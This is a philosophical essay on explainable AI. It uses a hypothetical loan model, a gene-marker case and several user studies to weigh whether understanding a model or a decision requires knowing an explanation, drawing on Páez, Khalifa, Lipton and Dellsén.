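Páez's second reason is that explanations of AI models go to people with very different knowledge and interests, most of whom will never become experts. He thinks XAI researchers often forget this and build explanatory models for themselves. Borrowing a phrase from Tim Miller and colleagues, he calls this "the inmates running the asylum". He wants researchers to start from what psychologists have found about how people ask questions and choose between answers.

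This is a good reason to doubt that delivering an explanation is enough. An engineer who receives the bank's derivation will probably understand the refusal, but a customer who receives it and has never seen a formula probably won't. But Khalifa's thesis requires a person to know the explanation, and a customer who can't read the derivation hardly knows what it states. On his view, the bank should find a correct explanation that this customer can come to know, such as that A would have passed with a debt of 2.

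If we call an explanation adequate only when its audience can use it, we again make the thesis true by definition. So we have to accept that some adequate explanations will be useless to the person who receives them.

*Put it to the Test*, a paper on XAI and scientific explanation, argues that the outputs of XAI methods can lead to genuine scientific understanding if scientists embed them suitably in their research. On this view, a biologist who uses a network in the laboratory could gain understanding from such outputs, but the thesis may not apply to loan applicants. A isn't doing research, won't compare rival explanations or run experiments, and will probably just believe the letter.

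Still, A wants to know why something happened, as does an engineer investigating a strange refusal. Khalifa's 2017 scale covers both, but the bank can't use it to determine how far up the scale A has to be. A doctor who uses a network to read mammograms has to decide when to overrule it, and a correct explanation of one image won't prepare her for the next. So the thesis covers applicants and doctors, but the bank or hospital needs some other way to decide how much each person should understand.

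### Why trust is a separate matter

Páez's third reason concerns trust. Several AI researchers have argued that people can't trust a decision without an explanation of it. Páez answers that even an explanation and a good record together aren't enough. He imagines a user who has seen a model predict accurately many times, has a clear explanation of its behaviour, and understands it as well as anyone could. She may still not trust it, because trusting a model means deciding to accept its output and act on it, and that decision also depends on her goals, her resources and how much risk she can bear. For instance, a large bank might follow a model's recommendation on a loan that would ruin a small credit union if it went bad, even though officers at both understand the model equally well.

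*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, a 2025 study that used a loan task, reports that one participant found the explanation very helpful but "hard to trust due to not knowing the mechanisms behind the AI".

Páez is right about trust, but his argument does little to support his position. The user in his example already has the best possible understanding, so the example shows that trust is distinct from understanding as well as from explanation. Researchers therefore won't get people to trust models by shifting their attention from explanation to understanding. Whether someone would bet money on a model is also irrelevant to whether having an explanation of it means she understands it.

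### Defining understanding by what people can do

Explanations are meant to help people understand, but Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) complain in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* that researchers have no clear definition of understanding and rarely study the concept itself. Páez offers a definition in the second half of *Axe the X in XAI*. He calls understanding a success concept and measures a person's understanding of a system by how successfully they use what they know about it.

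Páez takes much of this from the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski. On their view, a person who understands something can correctly answer what-if questions about it and say how to bring about a change she wants. Páez adds that people also show their understanding when they repair or improve a system, make money from it, or game it. No single standard of success applies, because different users need to do different things.

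By this test, Theo understands the bank's decisions and Mara doesn't, and the manager can find this out by asking them questions. Ylikoski says that understanding is a behavioural concept. We judge whether somebody has the right mental picture by how she performs, and it doesn't matter what underlies her ability.

That last part is a problem. Suppose a colleague puts the formula into a spreadsheet for Mara. She can now give the right decision for any applicant and try different numbers to find out what would get someone approved. If we judge understanding only by performance, she seems to have gone from no understanding to a great deal of it without learning anything about the model. We could require her to work without help, but that could rule out Theo too, since he may need pen and paper.

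A better response is to ask her harder questions. Applicant C has an income of 1 and a debt of 3, and a raise of 1 would leave C's score at −2. Mara can see this on the screen, but she can't explain, as Theo can, that the score stays the same because C would still earn less than C owes. However, requiring people to give the reason means requiring them to know an explanation, which brings the ability theory much closer to Khalifa's.

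A person can also succeed at one task and fail at nearly all the others. The counterfactual about a debt of 2 lets A work out how to get the loan, but not what would happen after a rise in income. Páez points out that Sandra Wachter and two co-authors, who introduced an influential counterfactual method, wanted explanations to help people "act rather than merely understand". He objects that such methods show users how to change an output but not why it changes.

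Timo Speith and colleagues have developed an account of understanding in XAI that allows for this. As Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, an ability such as prediction is evidence of understanding, but no single ability fully captures it. Treating abilities as evidence also deals with the opposite problem, that people can temporarily lose an ability for reasons unrelated to understanding. Theo still understands the formula when he has a migraine and gets his sums wrong. Khalifa can also accept abilities as evidence, so both sides can learn from experiments that measure them.

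### Asking people to predict the model

In the usual experiment, called forward simulation, a participant sees an input, often with an explanation, and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant changes the input to get a different output. For the applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 4, Theo would predict a refusal in the forward task. In the counterfactual task, he could raise the income to 9 or lower the debt to 3.

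*Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses both tasks to check whether people have an accurate mental model of how an AI decides. It also notes that a user's prediction may match the explanation instead of the AI's decision. Someone who has learned LIME's formula for A and applies it perfectly to applicant B will still be wrong about the model, because they will predict that B gets the loan when the bank refuses B.

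*CoAX* (2026) calls what forward simulation measures a "procedural capability" and treats it as a foundation for tasks such as auditing or improving a model. Its researchers first identify the reasoning strategies people use, then build computer models of those strategies, partly to diagnose bad explanations with fewer human participants.

Results from around 2020 were discouraging. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods on text and tables and found clear evidence in very few cases that explanations helped people predict a model's behavior. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped. Páez cites a 2020 experiment by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues in which saliency maps gave people very limited help in anticipating how a network would classify new images.

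Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. The models gave identical outputs but differed in how many input features they used and whether participants could see how they worked. Participants who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its outputs. But they didn't follow its advice more closely when doing so would have helped them, and transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspect information overload.

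These results matter for defining understanding by abilities, because the same change in a model improved one ability and worsened another. A bank that tested its loan officers only on prediction might conclude that a clearer display had worked, and then find that the officers missed more of the model's errors.

An experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021), which Páez also describes, came closer to the case of Mara. They tested whether people could identify the factor that had decided a system's advice, and separately whether they could predict its advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations improved the first ability but not the second, and counterfactual explanations improved neither, compared with no explanation. Khalifa can say that the name of a factor is only a small part of an explanation, since "It was the debt" leaves out how much debt is too much and what income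 has to do with it.

### What happened with fully correct explanations

In most such experiments, nobody knows exactly how accurate the explanations are. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both the AI and the data. They showed 200 people in Britain and the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, a series of wavy lines. Each line had a peak or a valley added to a short stretch, and the supposed AI classified the line by which one it had. Random bumps of about the same size made that stretch hard to find without help. A heat map marked the part of the line the AI had supposedly used.

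One group saw a heat map that covered exactly the right stretch. The researchers shifted it sideways for the other groups, so that it overlapped the right stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 lines, with feedback after each, and then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half of them right.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average correct predictions | Participants who named the real pattern |
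|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Compared with the fully correct heat map, the drops at 70% and 55% were large (0.76 and 0.87 standard deviations). The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, as it could have been anything from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 2.

The scores behind the 69% average were split. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, while many others did little better than guessing. All of them had received accurate information about every decision they saw, yet a large share still couldn't predict the AI. This is strong evidence that receiving a faithful explanation is not enough for understanding.

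It is much weaker evidence against Khalifa. The heat map showed people where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that a peak meant one label and a valley the other. It was as if the bank had told A to look at the debt and left A to discover the rest of the formula. Participants who never discovered the rule didn't know a full explanation of the AI's decisions, so Khalifa would agree that they understood those decisions poorly or not at all.

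The researchers also asked people what pattern the AI used, and those answers are more relevant to the reductionist. In the group with fully correct heat maps, 14 people described the real pattern, and 12 of those predicted at least 80% of the lines correctly. He should expect this, since the people who knew the explanation could mostly use it. At 85% overlap, however, 9 of the 17 people who described the pattern correctly scored below 80%. These 9 may be cases like Mara, but their heat maps were slightly misplaced, which could have led them to the wrong bump. The researchers also sometimes counted a brief mention of "peaks" as a correct answer, so some of the 9 may not have known the pattern.

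Other people could predict but not explain. Of the 23 good predictors with fully correct heat maps, 9 described the wrong pattern and 2 said they had found none. They may have learned to link the shape under the coloured patch with a label without realizing that this was the rule, or they may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a single written question can't distinguish these possibilities.

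The manager's quiz for Mara and Theo has a similar weakness. A trainee who believed the bank approves everyone who owes 3 or less and refuses everyone else would get all three new applicants right. But this rule gives the wrong answer for A and for the later applicant with an income of 9 and a debt of 4, who passes. If the manager had stopped after three questions, she would have credited this trainee with the same understanding as Theo. A good test therefore needs cases where tempting wrong rules give different answers from the model.

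Baer and colleagues' experiment has other limits. It had no group without explanations, so the near-guessing results at 70% and 55% could mean that bad heat maps are useless or that they mislead. The decision rule was far simpler than a real network's, and participants spent only about 12 minutes in total. Someone who uses a model every day for a year might learn much more from the same heat maps. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with a group that is told the rule in plain words, and check that its members remember it before they start predicting. Any who still failed would know the explanation but be unable to apply it.

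### The illusion of understanding

People are poor judges of their own understanding, even of everyday things. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in which people were confident that they knew how things like bicycles and zippers work, but became much less confident when they had to explain them in detail. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* also describes a study by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people who had seen explanations of an AI felt that they understood it, but then did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

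The feeling of understanding isn't always mistaken. According to *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), which is about explainer videos in education, people are under an illusion only when they misjudge how well they understand. Theo's confidence is justified. The bank needs to know whether it can tell Theo from Mara by asking them how well they understand.

The experiment with the wavy lines suggests that people's ratings of their own understanding are an unreliable guide to how well they can predict what the AI will do. With fully correct heat maps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, where people were close to guessing, 40% and 37% still agreed. Baer and colleagues found weak to moderate correlations between people's ratings and their predictions when the heat maps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), and mostly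 very small ones otherwise. Even with correct heat maps, the ratings carried little information about people who predicted badly. These are exploratory results from small groups, but they suggest that self-reports are least useful for finding the people who need more help.

Some of these participants may have formed a coherent idea of the wrong pattern. Strevens allows for a narrow sense of understanding in which a person fully grasps an explanation that is coherent but false. In that sense, the participants might have understood something, and their feeling had some basis. But they didn't understand why the AI labelled the lines as it did, which was what the researchers had asked them about.

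Many studies still measure only the feeling of understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) had language models write explanations of the charts that XAI methods produce, and compared people's ratings with and without the text. Among 128 participants, the text raised perceived understanding by an estimated 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. These ratings can't show that fluent explanations help people read such charts, though they may well help. Baer and colleagues mention earlier studies in which even incorrect explanations increased trust.

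The feeling of understanding can also go down. In the 2025 loan study, people who received counterfactual explanations reported understanding the explanations less well than people who received feature-based ones. Counterfactuals might be worse explanations, or they might have made people notice how much they didn't know, which would be some improvement. We can't tell without testing what people could do.

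People can gain false confidence by filling gaps in an explanation without noticing. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports that when an explanation lacked information users wanted, they often made up plausible assumptions to reach an answer. Suppose the bank sends A only the SHAP values, −1 for income and −4 for debt, and A wants to know whether paying off one unit of debt would be enough. A can't tell from these values alone. But A owes 2 units more than the average applicant, so A may assume that each unit of debt lowers the score by 2 points and expect a new score of 1, which would just pass.

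A would get the loan at this bank by luck, since A would have felt just as sure at the rival bank, which has the same SHAP values, and been refused again.

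## Whether a model can be understood without an explanation

A wouldn't have had to guess if the bank's website had a calculator that returned the score for any income and debt. A could have entered the new debt and read off the result, without anyone explaining anything. Páez thinks people can come to understand opaque models without explanations. If he is right, Khalifa's 2012 thesis is false.

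### Lipton's cases

Páez takes the idea from Peter Lipton. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, Lipton asks what people get from answers to their why-questions, and says the intrinsic good of explanation is understanding. His *Understanding Without Explanation* (2009) identifies understanding with the benefits of an explanation, which he takes to be knowledge of causes, necessity, possibility and how phenomena are unified. If people can get one of these benefits in another way, they can get understanding that way too. Because Lipton limits the claim to understanding why something is so, it directly challenges Khalifa.

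Lipton's best-known case is about Mars, which, seen from Earth, sometimes appears to stop and move backwards against the stars. A person who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can see that this happens when the Earth overtakes Mars. Lipton thinks she then understands the backward motion, even if she can't put what she has learned into words and has to show people the orrery instead. He holds that an explanation must be explicit, so on his view she knows the cause but has no explanation. He says much the same about a scientist who has become expert at using a complicated machine.

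Lipton's example of knowledge of necessity is Galileo's argument that heavy objects don't fall faster than light ones. If they did, a light object tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy object alone. But the pair is heavier than the heavy object, so it should also fall faster. It can't do both, so acceleration must be independent of mass. Lipton thinks this argument gives us understanding, although it only derives a contradiction and doesn't directly explain why mass makes no difference.

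Lipton's example for possibility is a fixed boxing match. Baker, the better boxer, has agreed to go down in the tenth round, but Able knocks him out in the fifth with a lucky punch. Lipton thinks that someone who knows only about the fix has some understanding of why Able won, because she knows that Able would have won anyway.

The case for unification comes from Thomas Kuhn. Scientists learn to solve new problems by seeing that they resemble problems with known solutions, often without being able to state the resemblance. Lipton says they learn by analogy, without an explanation, how different phenomena fit together.

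### What Strevens and Khalifa reply

Strevens denies that Lipton has found cases where someone understands why something happens without having an explanation. He thinks the person with the orrery grasps a correct explanation but can't articulate it. Someone else could state the same explanation, so it isn't inexpressible. Galileo's argument relies on our intuition that tying things together with a rope doesn't change how they fall. If that intuition is part of the correct physics, we have implicitly grasped part of an explanation, and if it isn't, we only have the impression of understanding.

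Strevens also says that the boxing spectator has the wrong explanation of Able's win. A similar case at the bank makes this seem right. Suppose a clerk has orders to reject A's application whatever its score, but the model refuses it first and the clerk never sees it. A friend of A's who knows only about the clerk understands why A had no chance, but not why A was refused. If she advised A to complain about the clerk, the complaint would be about someone who played no part in the refusal.

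Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* (2013), concedes much more. He accepts that Lipton's cases involve some understanding without explanation, which is hard to reconcile with his "if and only if" claim from 2012. He now defends a weaker claim, that knowing a good and correct explanation is the ideal by which we should measure other ways of understanding. He argues that this implies that whenever someone understands a phenomenon without an explanation, there is a correct and reasonably good explanation that would give her the same understanding and more. He calls this the Superior Explanation Thesis.

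In the boxing match, the superior explanation is that Able won because of his punch in the fifth round and would have won in the tenth if he hadn't landed it. In Galileo's case, the superior explanation is an account of what acceleration does depend on, and anyone who had it could also rule out mass.

Khalifa responds to Lipton's orrery example with a dilemma. If nobody can know an explanation without being able to put it into words, then a person who can use the orrery and also say what it shows knows more than a person who can only use it, because she also knows which words refer to which causes. If people can know an explanation without words, then the silent user may already know one, and the case isn't an example of understanding without explanation. Khalifa points out that a mute person can explain in sign language how a switch starts a machine, and he sees no principled reason to deny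 that someone who demonstrates the switch with improvised gestures is explaining it too.

Khalifa withdraws the concession in his 2017 book. According to Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation*, he holds there that Galileo's argument provides only "proto-understanding", which a person can have without even minimally understanding the phenomenon. Lipton's cases therefore count against the 2012 thesis if we accept Khalifa's 2013 verdicts, but not if we accept his later ones.

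### Trying out debts on the loan model

In AI, the counterpart of the orrery is trying out inputs. Páez says people can obviously gain causal knowledge by adjusting a lever, a button or an input variable and watching the effects, even if they can't put that knowledge into words.

Suppose a debt adviser who wants to help A can use the bank's calculator. She keeps the income at 4, which is A's income, and enters debts from 0 to 4, but doesn't try an income of 6. The table also gives the scores from a different model, 4 − debt − 2 × max(0, debt − 2), which ignores income.

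| Income | Debt | Loan model | Debt-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4, approve | 4, approve |
| 4 | 1 | 3, approve | 3, approve |
| 4 | 2 | 2, approve | 2, approve |
| 4 | 3 | −1, refuse | −1, refuse |
| 4 | 4 | −4, refuse | −4, refuse |
| 6 | 3 | 1, approve | −1, refuse |

The adviser has learned that at A's income, approval stops between a debt of 2 and a debt of 3, so she can tell A to pay off one unit. But she hasn't learned that an income of 6 would get an applicant with a debt of 3 approved. Her five results fit both models, and under the debt-only model a raise would not help A.

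Khalifa's 2013 reply handles this easily. Anyone who knows the loan formula and A's numbers can work out the adviser's five scores and the sixth. That person understands everything the adviser does about A's refusal, and more. The formula is also short enough for most people to learn.

But the adviser may already have an explanation. She knows that, given A's income, the debt of 3 made the difference between approval and refusal. If explanations cite what made a difference, as Khalifa mostly assumes, she knows a correct explanation, though a thin one. Páez would object that a statement about what would have changed the outcome is hypothetical, while an explanation has to be factual. But the adviser can easily turn her hypothetical statement into a factual one by saying that the bank refused A's loan, rather than approving it, because A owed 3.

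She can't explain why the score drops by 3 between debts of 2 and 3 after dropping by only 1 at each earlier step, but she has seen that it does. Strevens calls this "understanding that" and agrees that it requires no explanation.

### Similar cases, analogies and surrogates

The bank could also show A the files of former applicants. A design guide from Microsoft recommends retrieving examples similar to the user's own input to help users by "showing rather than telling". Páez counts examples among the alternatives to explanation and compares them to the worked examples in a logic textbook. At first, a student's understanding of a rule is tied to the examples, but she needs them less as she learns to use the rule in new situations.

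A single example can fail to show A which features mattered. Suppose the bank also refused a 38-year-old tenant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3.1, and it shows A that file. A can't tell whether the debt, the age or the rented flat mattered. A would learn much more from a second, approved file that differed only in having a debt of 2. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) address a similar problem with images, where case-based methods usually display a whole picture from the training data. Their algorithms isolate several clear parts of the image in question and connect them to the relevant training cases.

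Mann (2025), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, explains in more detail when examples help. She builds on Elgin's idea that an example refers to some of its own features and plays down the rest. Suppose a novice wants to recognize a species of bird. Mann would call a photograph of an atypical specimen surrounded by other birds a sample, and a field guide drawing that emphasizes the markings that matter an exemplar. She argues that methods for explaining image classifiers tend to produce samples, which users may easily misread. A good exemplar lets users judge new images that share the features it emphasizes. No single exemplar can show everything a large network relies on, so users may need several, and at some point there are too many to manage.

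But Mann presents her exemplars as visual explanations. She assumes that to understand why a classifier puts certain images in a class, people need an explanation that specifies how the class depends on features of the image, and her exemplars convey this dependence. *XAI with Machine Teaching When Humans Are (Not) Informed About the Irrelevant Features* similarly describes one advantage of teaching by example as "the human creates their own explanation". On both accounts, users of examples end up with an explanation, even though nobody has stated it to them, so neither account is much help to someone looking for understanding without explanation.

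Users who don't find the explanation can make serious mistakes about the model. According to Páez, methods that retrieve similar cases rely on the assumption that similar inputs produce similar outputs. At an income of 4, an applicant who owes 2.3 scores 1.1 and gets the loan, while one who owes 2.4 scores 0.8 and doesn't. A person who knows only that the two applicants are nearly the same has no reason to expect different decisions.

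Analogies raise the same issue. The bank could tell A that its model treats debt like income tax with two brackets. At A's income, each of the first 2 units of debt lowers the score by 1 point, and each further unit lowers it by 3. People who know how tax brackets work can calculate that A's debt lowers the score by 5 points, to −1. But people often think that a higher tax rate applies to their entire income, and anyone who made the same mistake here would deduct 9 points and expect a score of −5.

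Khalifa uses a general argument about analogies against Lipton's example from Kuhn. If an analogy conveys the general pattern behind the two cases it compares, the person who follows it tacitly knows something explanatory. If it doesn't, someone who knows the pattern understands more than someone who has only the analogy. A's tax analogy conveys the pattern to people who understand tax, but it is hard to see what anyone else would learn from it.

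Surrogate models fit this argument even better than analogies do. A surrogate makes explicit how the output depends on the inputs, and if it is accurate enough, Khalifa can call it an approximately correct explanation.

### When the superior explanation is too hard for people

Khalifa's Superior Explanation Thesis is less convincing for very large networks. He defines a reasonably good explanation as one that disinterested readers would recognize as neither "borderline dreadful nor superhumanly demanding". A derivation with millions of terms surely counts as superhumanly demanding. Khalifa therefore needs a shorter explanation that contains everything the loan officer understands about a large network's decisions, which she has learned to predict over two years.

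A superior explanation may exist. If the engineers can trace a refusal to a few dozen neurons, they can give the officer an explanation that people can follow, though it would still have to cover what she already knows. If the refusal depends a little on nearly every weight, the engineers may have nothing better than an approximate formula. Suppose the officer has learned to recognize several hundred kinds of applicant for whom this formula is wrong. She may still learn things from the formula, but it doesn't cover everything she knows, so it isn't superior in Khalifa's sense.

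Khalifa constructs superior explanations by imagining someone who knows the same things as the person with tacit knowledge and can also put them into words. For a machine that starts when someone flips a switch, this takes one sentence. The officer's several hundred patterns might fill a book that nobody could keep in mind. Even if they fit on a page, she would only have learned to describe what she already knew, and nothing new about the network. Khalifa thinks being able to describe what one knows still improves understanding. He mentions students who protest that their essays don't show how much they understand, a complaint that is often unconvincing. But this seems a small gain to base the thesis on.

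He says that his examples provide some evidence for the thesis and shift the burden of proof, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. He also notes that someone could accept Lipton's account of understanding while holding that some correct explanations are unknowable. The superior explanation of a large network may well be unknowable, at least to people.

Dellsén describes a more extreme case, in which no explanation exists. Physicists can measure the constant that fixes the strength of electromagnetic forces (about 1/137), but perhaps nothing explains why it has that value. If so, he argues, physicists who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than those still wondering, even though they had not explained the value. The large network isn't quite like this, because its weights and the application do explain the refusal. That explanation can still serve as an ideal, since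 Khalifa allows ideals to exceed anything people achieve, but it can't be the reasonably good explanation that his thesis requires.

This would be a problem for the Superior Explanation Thesis, but it wouldn't yet prove Lipton right. Each of the officer's patterns shows which features of an application made a difference, so a defender of the thesis can reply that the officer has several hundred explanations and just can't state them.

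### Understanding the model as a whole

Páez cannot easily use the officer or the adviser against Khalifa, because he doubts that either understands the decisions. He writes that people who tinker with a model's inputs get only functional generalizations with "a very weak inductive base". For example, if a network takes 200 inputs, an adviser who tries five values of each while keeping the others fixed needs at most 1,000 runs. But those values can be combined in 5²⁰⁰ ways, a number with 140 digits, and she learns almost nothing about how the inputs interact.

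Páez thinks that real counterfactual reasoning requires knowledge of how the model works. Following Grimm, he concludes that understanding-why is a local form of objectual understanding, so people can't understand a decision without some understanding of the model as a whole. The calculator and most of the similar-case methods don't provide this, because they only show how outputs relate to inputs. He says that someone who settles for such functional understanding has to some extent given up on explaining why the model does what it does. He considers surrogate models necessary even for understanding individual decisions.

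This brings Páez much closer to Khalifa than his talk of alternative paths suggests. On Khalifa's 2017 model, objectual understanding is just a large amount of explanatory understanding. Someone who understands the whole loan model knows why it refused A, B and C, why it approved the average applicant, and how these explanations are related. If Khalifa is right, Páez is requiring people to know a number of explanations when he requires some understanding of the model behind a decision.

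Dellsén rejects this reduction. On his account, a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of its dependence relations, such as cause and effect. She understands it better as her model improves. Explanations usually rest on the same relations, but Dellsén argues that people can improve their models without learning to explain anything about the phenomenon.

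Dellsén gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons orbit at fixed radii. The fixed orbits explained why atoms give off light only at certain wavelengths, but Bohr had no explanation of the orbits themselves. Dellsén says that Bohr improved our understanding of the atom by explaining something else, the light it gives off. Similarly, Theo, the trainee who can apply the loan formula to anyone, can explain every score but has no idea why the penalty starts at a debt of 2.

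Khalifa could answer that understanding the loan model means understanding why it gives the scores it does, and Theo can explain many of those scores. This answer seems good enough for AI. The bank's customers and regulators mostly want to understand what the model does, and anyone who understood a network as Bohr understood the atom would be able to explain some of its outputs.

Dellsén's case of independence is harder to dismiss. The sun and the moon look almost the same size from Earth, and astronomers once suspected a connection. But the sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon and about 400 times as far away, and the two apparent sizes are unrelated. Dellsén thinks people who learn this understand the sizes a little better, just as people understand falling objects a little better when they learn from Galileo that acceleration doesn't depend on mass.

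Regulators often look for this kind of independence. Suppose a regulator changes the postcode on thousands of applications to the bank's large network, and no decision changes. She has good evidence that postcodes don't affect its decisions, at least for applicants like those she tried, but she still can't explain a single refusal. On Dellsén's account, she now understands the network slightly better. On Khalifa's, she has ruled out one potential explanation, but she doesn't understand the refusals even minimally unless she also believes a correct one.

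Both can be right, because they are talking about different things. The regulator knows more about the network, and negative results may be among the most reliable things anyone knows about a very large network. But if A asks why the bank refused the loan, "not because of your postcode" won't help A much. Dellsén agrees that Galileo's argument gives only a modest and incomplete understanding of acceleration. So independence gives us some objectual understanding without an explanation, but no understanding of why the bank refused anyone.

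### When anything that helps counts as an explanation

A defender of Khalifa could reply that the regulator has explained something, namely why two applicants who differ only in their postcodes get the same decision. He has already said that the silent user of the orrery knows an explanation and that the officer knows hundreds she can't state. If he keeps broadening the term in this way, he will end up counting anything that helps people understand as an explanation, and then nobody could understand without one.

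Páez has the same worry about how XAI researchers use the word. Developers have a practical reason to use it loosely. The occasions the Microsoft guide lists for showing similar examples include when a policy or regulation requires the system to provide an explanation. If any similar example counts as an explanation, the bank could meet such a requirement by sending A the tenant's file, even if A could learn nothing from it.

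Khalifa's 2013 paper guards against this by arguing that a person can have a visual model, an analogy, a valid deduction or a skill at manipulating something and still not understand why anything is so. Many people can ride a bicycle without knowing the physics that makes it possible. The analogy that four is to "number" as D is to "letter" is a good one, but it doesn't tell anyone why four is a number. So we should ask whether what the user knows after using the calculator or the tenant's file amounts to an explanation, rather than whether the calculator or the file is itself an explanation.

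Knowing a lot about a set of decisions is sometimes not enough to understand them. A clerk who had memorized a bank's decisions on 1,000 old applications could say what happened to each applicant, but not what would have changed any of the results. He would know no explanation of the decisions, and hardly anyone would say that he understood them.

Whether the adviser can understand a model without an explanation depends on the theory of explanation. Suppose the defender adopts Woodward's theory and also tests understanding with what-if questions. Woodward's explanations answer such questions, so anyone who passes the test will also know an explanation. This result shows little, because the defender's choice of theory and test guarantees it. The new mechanists require people to know a system's parts and what those parts do. By that standard, neither the adviser nor the officer can explain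 a refusal, and whether they understand one is an open question.

Because Páez has doubts about tinkering, he would agree with Khalifa that the adviser and the officer understand little. They would disagree about someone who has a good surrogate of the large network and can work out how the network's scores depend on income and debt, but knows nothing about its neurons. Páez thinks she can understand the network's decisions. A defender who has adopted the mechanists' standard must deny this, and needs a better reason than her lack of an explanation.

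## Whether explaining a model explains what it predicts

Suppose the user of this surrogate does understand the network's decisions. The bank trained the network on old loans to predict repayment. She can tell A why the score was so low, but she may have no idea why people with A's income and debt fail to repay their loans, because that is a fact about borrowers rather than about the network.

This difference doesn't matter when A asks about the refusal. The bank decides by the score, so whatever explains the score also explains the refusal. But scientists' networks usually only predict a disease, a storm or the shape of a protein, and scientists explain the network because they hope to learn about the disease, the storm or the protein.

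### A marker that always accompanies the gene

In a hypothetical case, a faulty gene causes a disease. Next to the gene lies a harmless stretch of DNA, the marker, and everyone who inherits one also inherits the other. Researchers train a network on the records of 1,000 people. The 100 who have the gene and the marker are all ill, and the 900 who have neither are all healthy. During training, the network happens to learn to predict the disease from the marker rather than the gene. Its predictions are correct for all 1,000 people and for everyone the researchers test later.

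A good attribution method would give the marker all the credit for these predictions, and engineers who traced the circuit would agree. Here is how the network compares with another one that uses the gene:

| Person | Gene | Marker | Health | Marker network | Gene network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patient | yes | yes | ill | ill | ill |
| Typical healthy person | no | no | healthy | healthy | healthy |
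| Patient without the marker | yes | no | ill | healthy | ill |
| Patient with a repaired gene | no | yes | healthy | ill | healthy |

The people in the last two rows could exist only if someone edited their DNA. If doctors removed the marker from a patient, the network would predict good health, but the patient would still be ill. So the explanation is completely faithful to the network, but a treatment based on it wouldn't work.

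Mistakes of this sort can last a long time. In *Put it to the Test*, Florian Boge and Axel Mosig describe how the British navy began giving all its sailors lemons against scurvy in 1797. The remedy worked, but for more than a century it also kept failing for no apparent reason. People had boiled the juice or stored it in copper to preserve it, not knowing that the vitamin C in fresh lemons prevented scurvy.

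### Opacity or weak evidence

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to scientists understanding a phenomenon with a network is link uncertainty, not opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Sullivan starts from a much simpler model. In 1971, Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether a city could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. By the time no coin had to move, the board was segregated.

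This is a how-possibly explanation, because it identifies something that could produce segregation. A how-actually explanation identifies what does produce it in real cities. According to Sullivan, Schelling's model couldn't provide one until about twenty years later, when researchers found limited evidence that such preferences do affect where people live. Nobody had to learn more about the model itself. It makes no difference to our understanding of cities whether Schelling used coins or a computer, or in what order the coins moved.

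Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with melanoma, so they can use the network to help explain to patients why a mole needs a biopsy.

The evidence is weaker for another network, Deep Patient, which learned from the medical records of over 700,000 people and predicts 78 medical problems. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes in routine check-ups, so the number of tests was little help in predicting it. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which do not cause disease.

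The link between a model and what it predicts is weakest for a network that guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs of each of two men, one gay and one straight, it told them apart 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation, though they acknowledged that many of the features it used, such as grooming, were cultural.

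The comparison gives good reason to think that the evidence matters. It can't show that opacity is irrelevant, because all three networks are equally opaque. To find out whether scientists would understand more if they understood the network better, we would have to compare cases where they understand the network to different degrees.

### Whether scientists must understand the network too

Boge and Mosig report that the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept Sullivan's claim for a weak notion of understanding but reject it for explanatory understanding. Scientists can gain some objectual understanding from an opaque network, for instance by learning which things go together. But to understand why people fall ill, they need something close to a how-actually explanation, which a how-possibly explanation may fall well short of.

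Räz and Beisbart also doubt that a network is much like Schelling's checkerboard. Schelling chose his rule and could state it in a sentence, whereas a network acquires its rule in training, and its developers may not know which features it uses or why it does well on new cases. In a 2017 experiment, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on training images, and networks still memorized them. Networks of the same kind generalize well when the labels are correct, and the standard theories couldn't explain the difference. If nobody knows why a network succeeds, the reason may be unrelated to the causes of the phenomenon it predicts.

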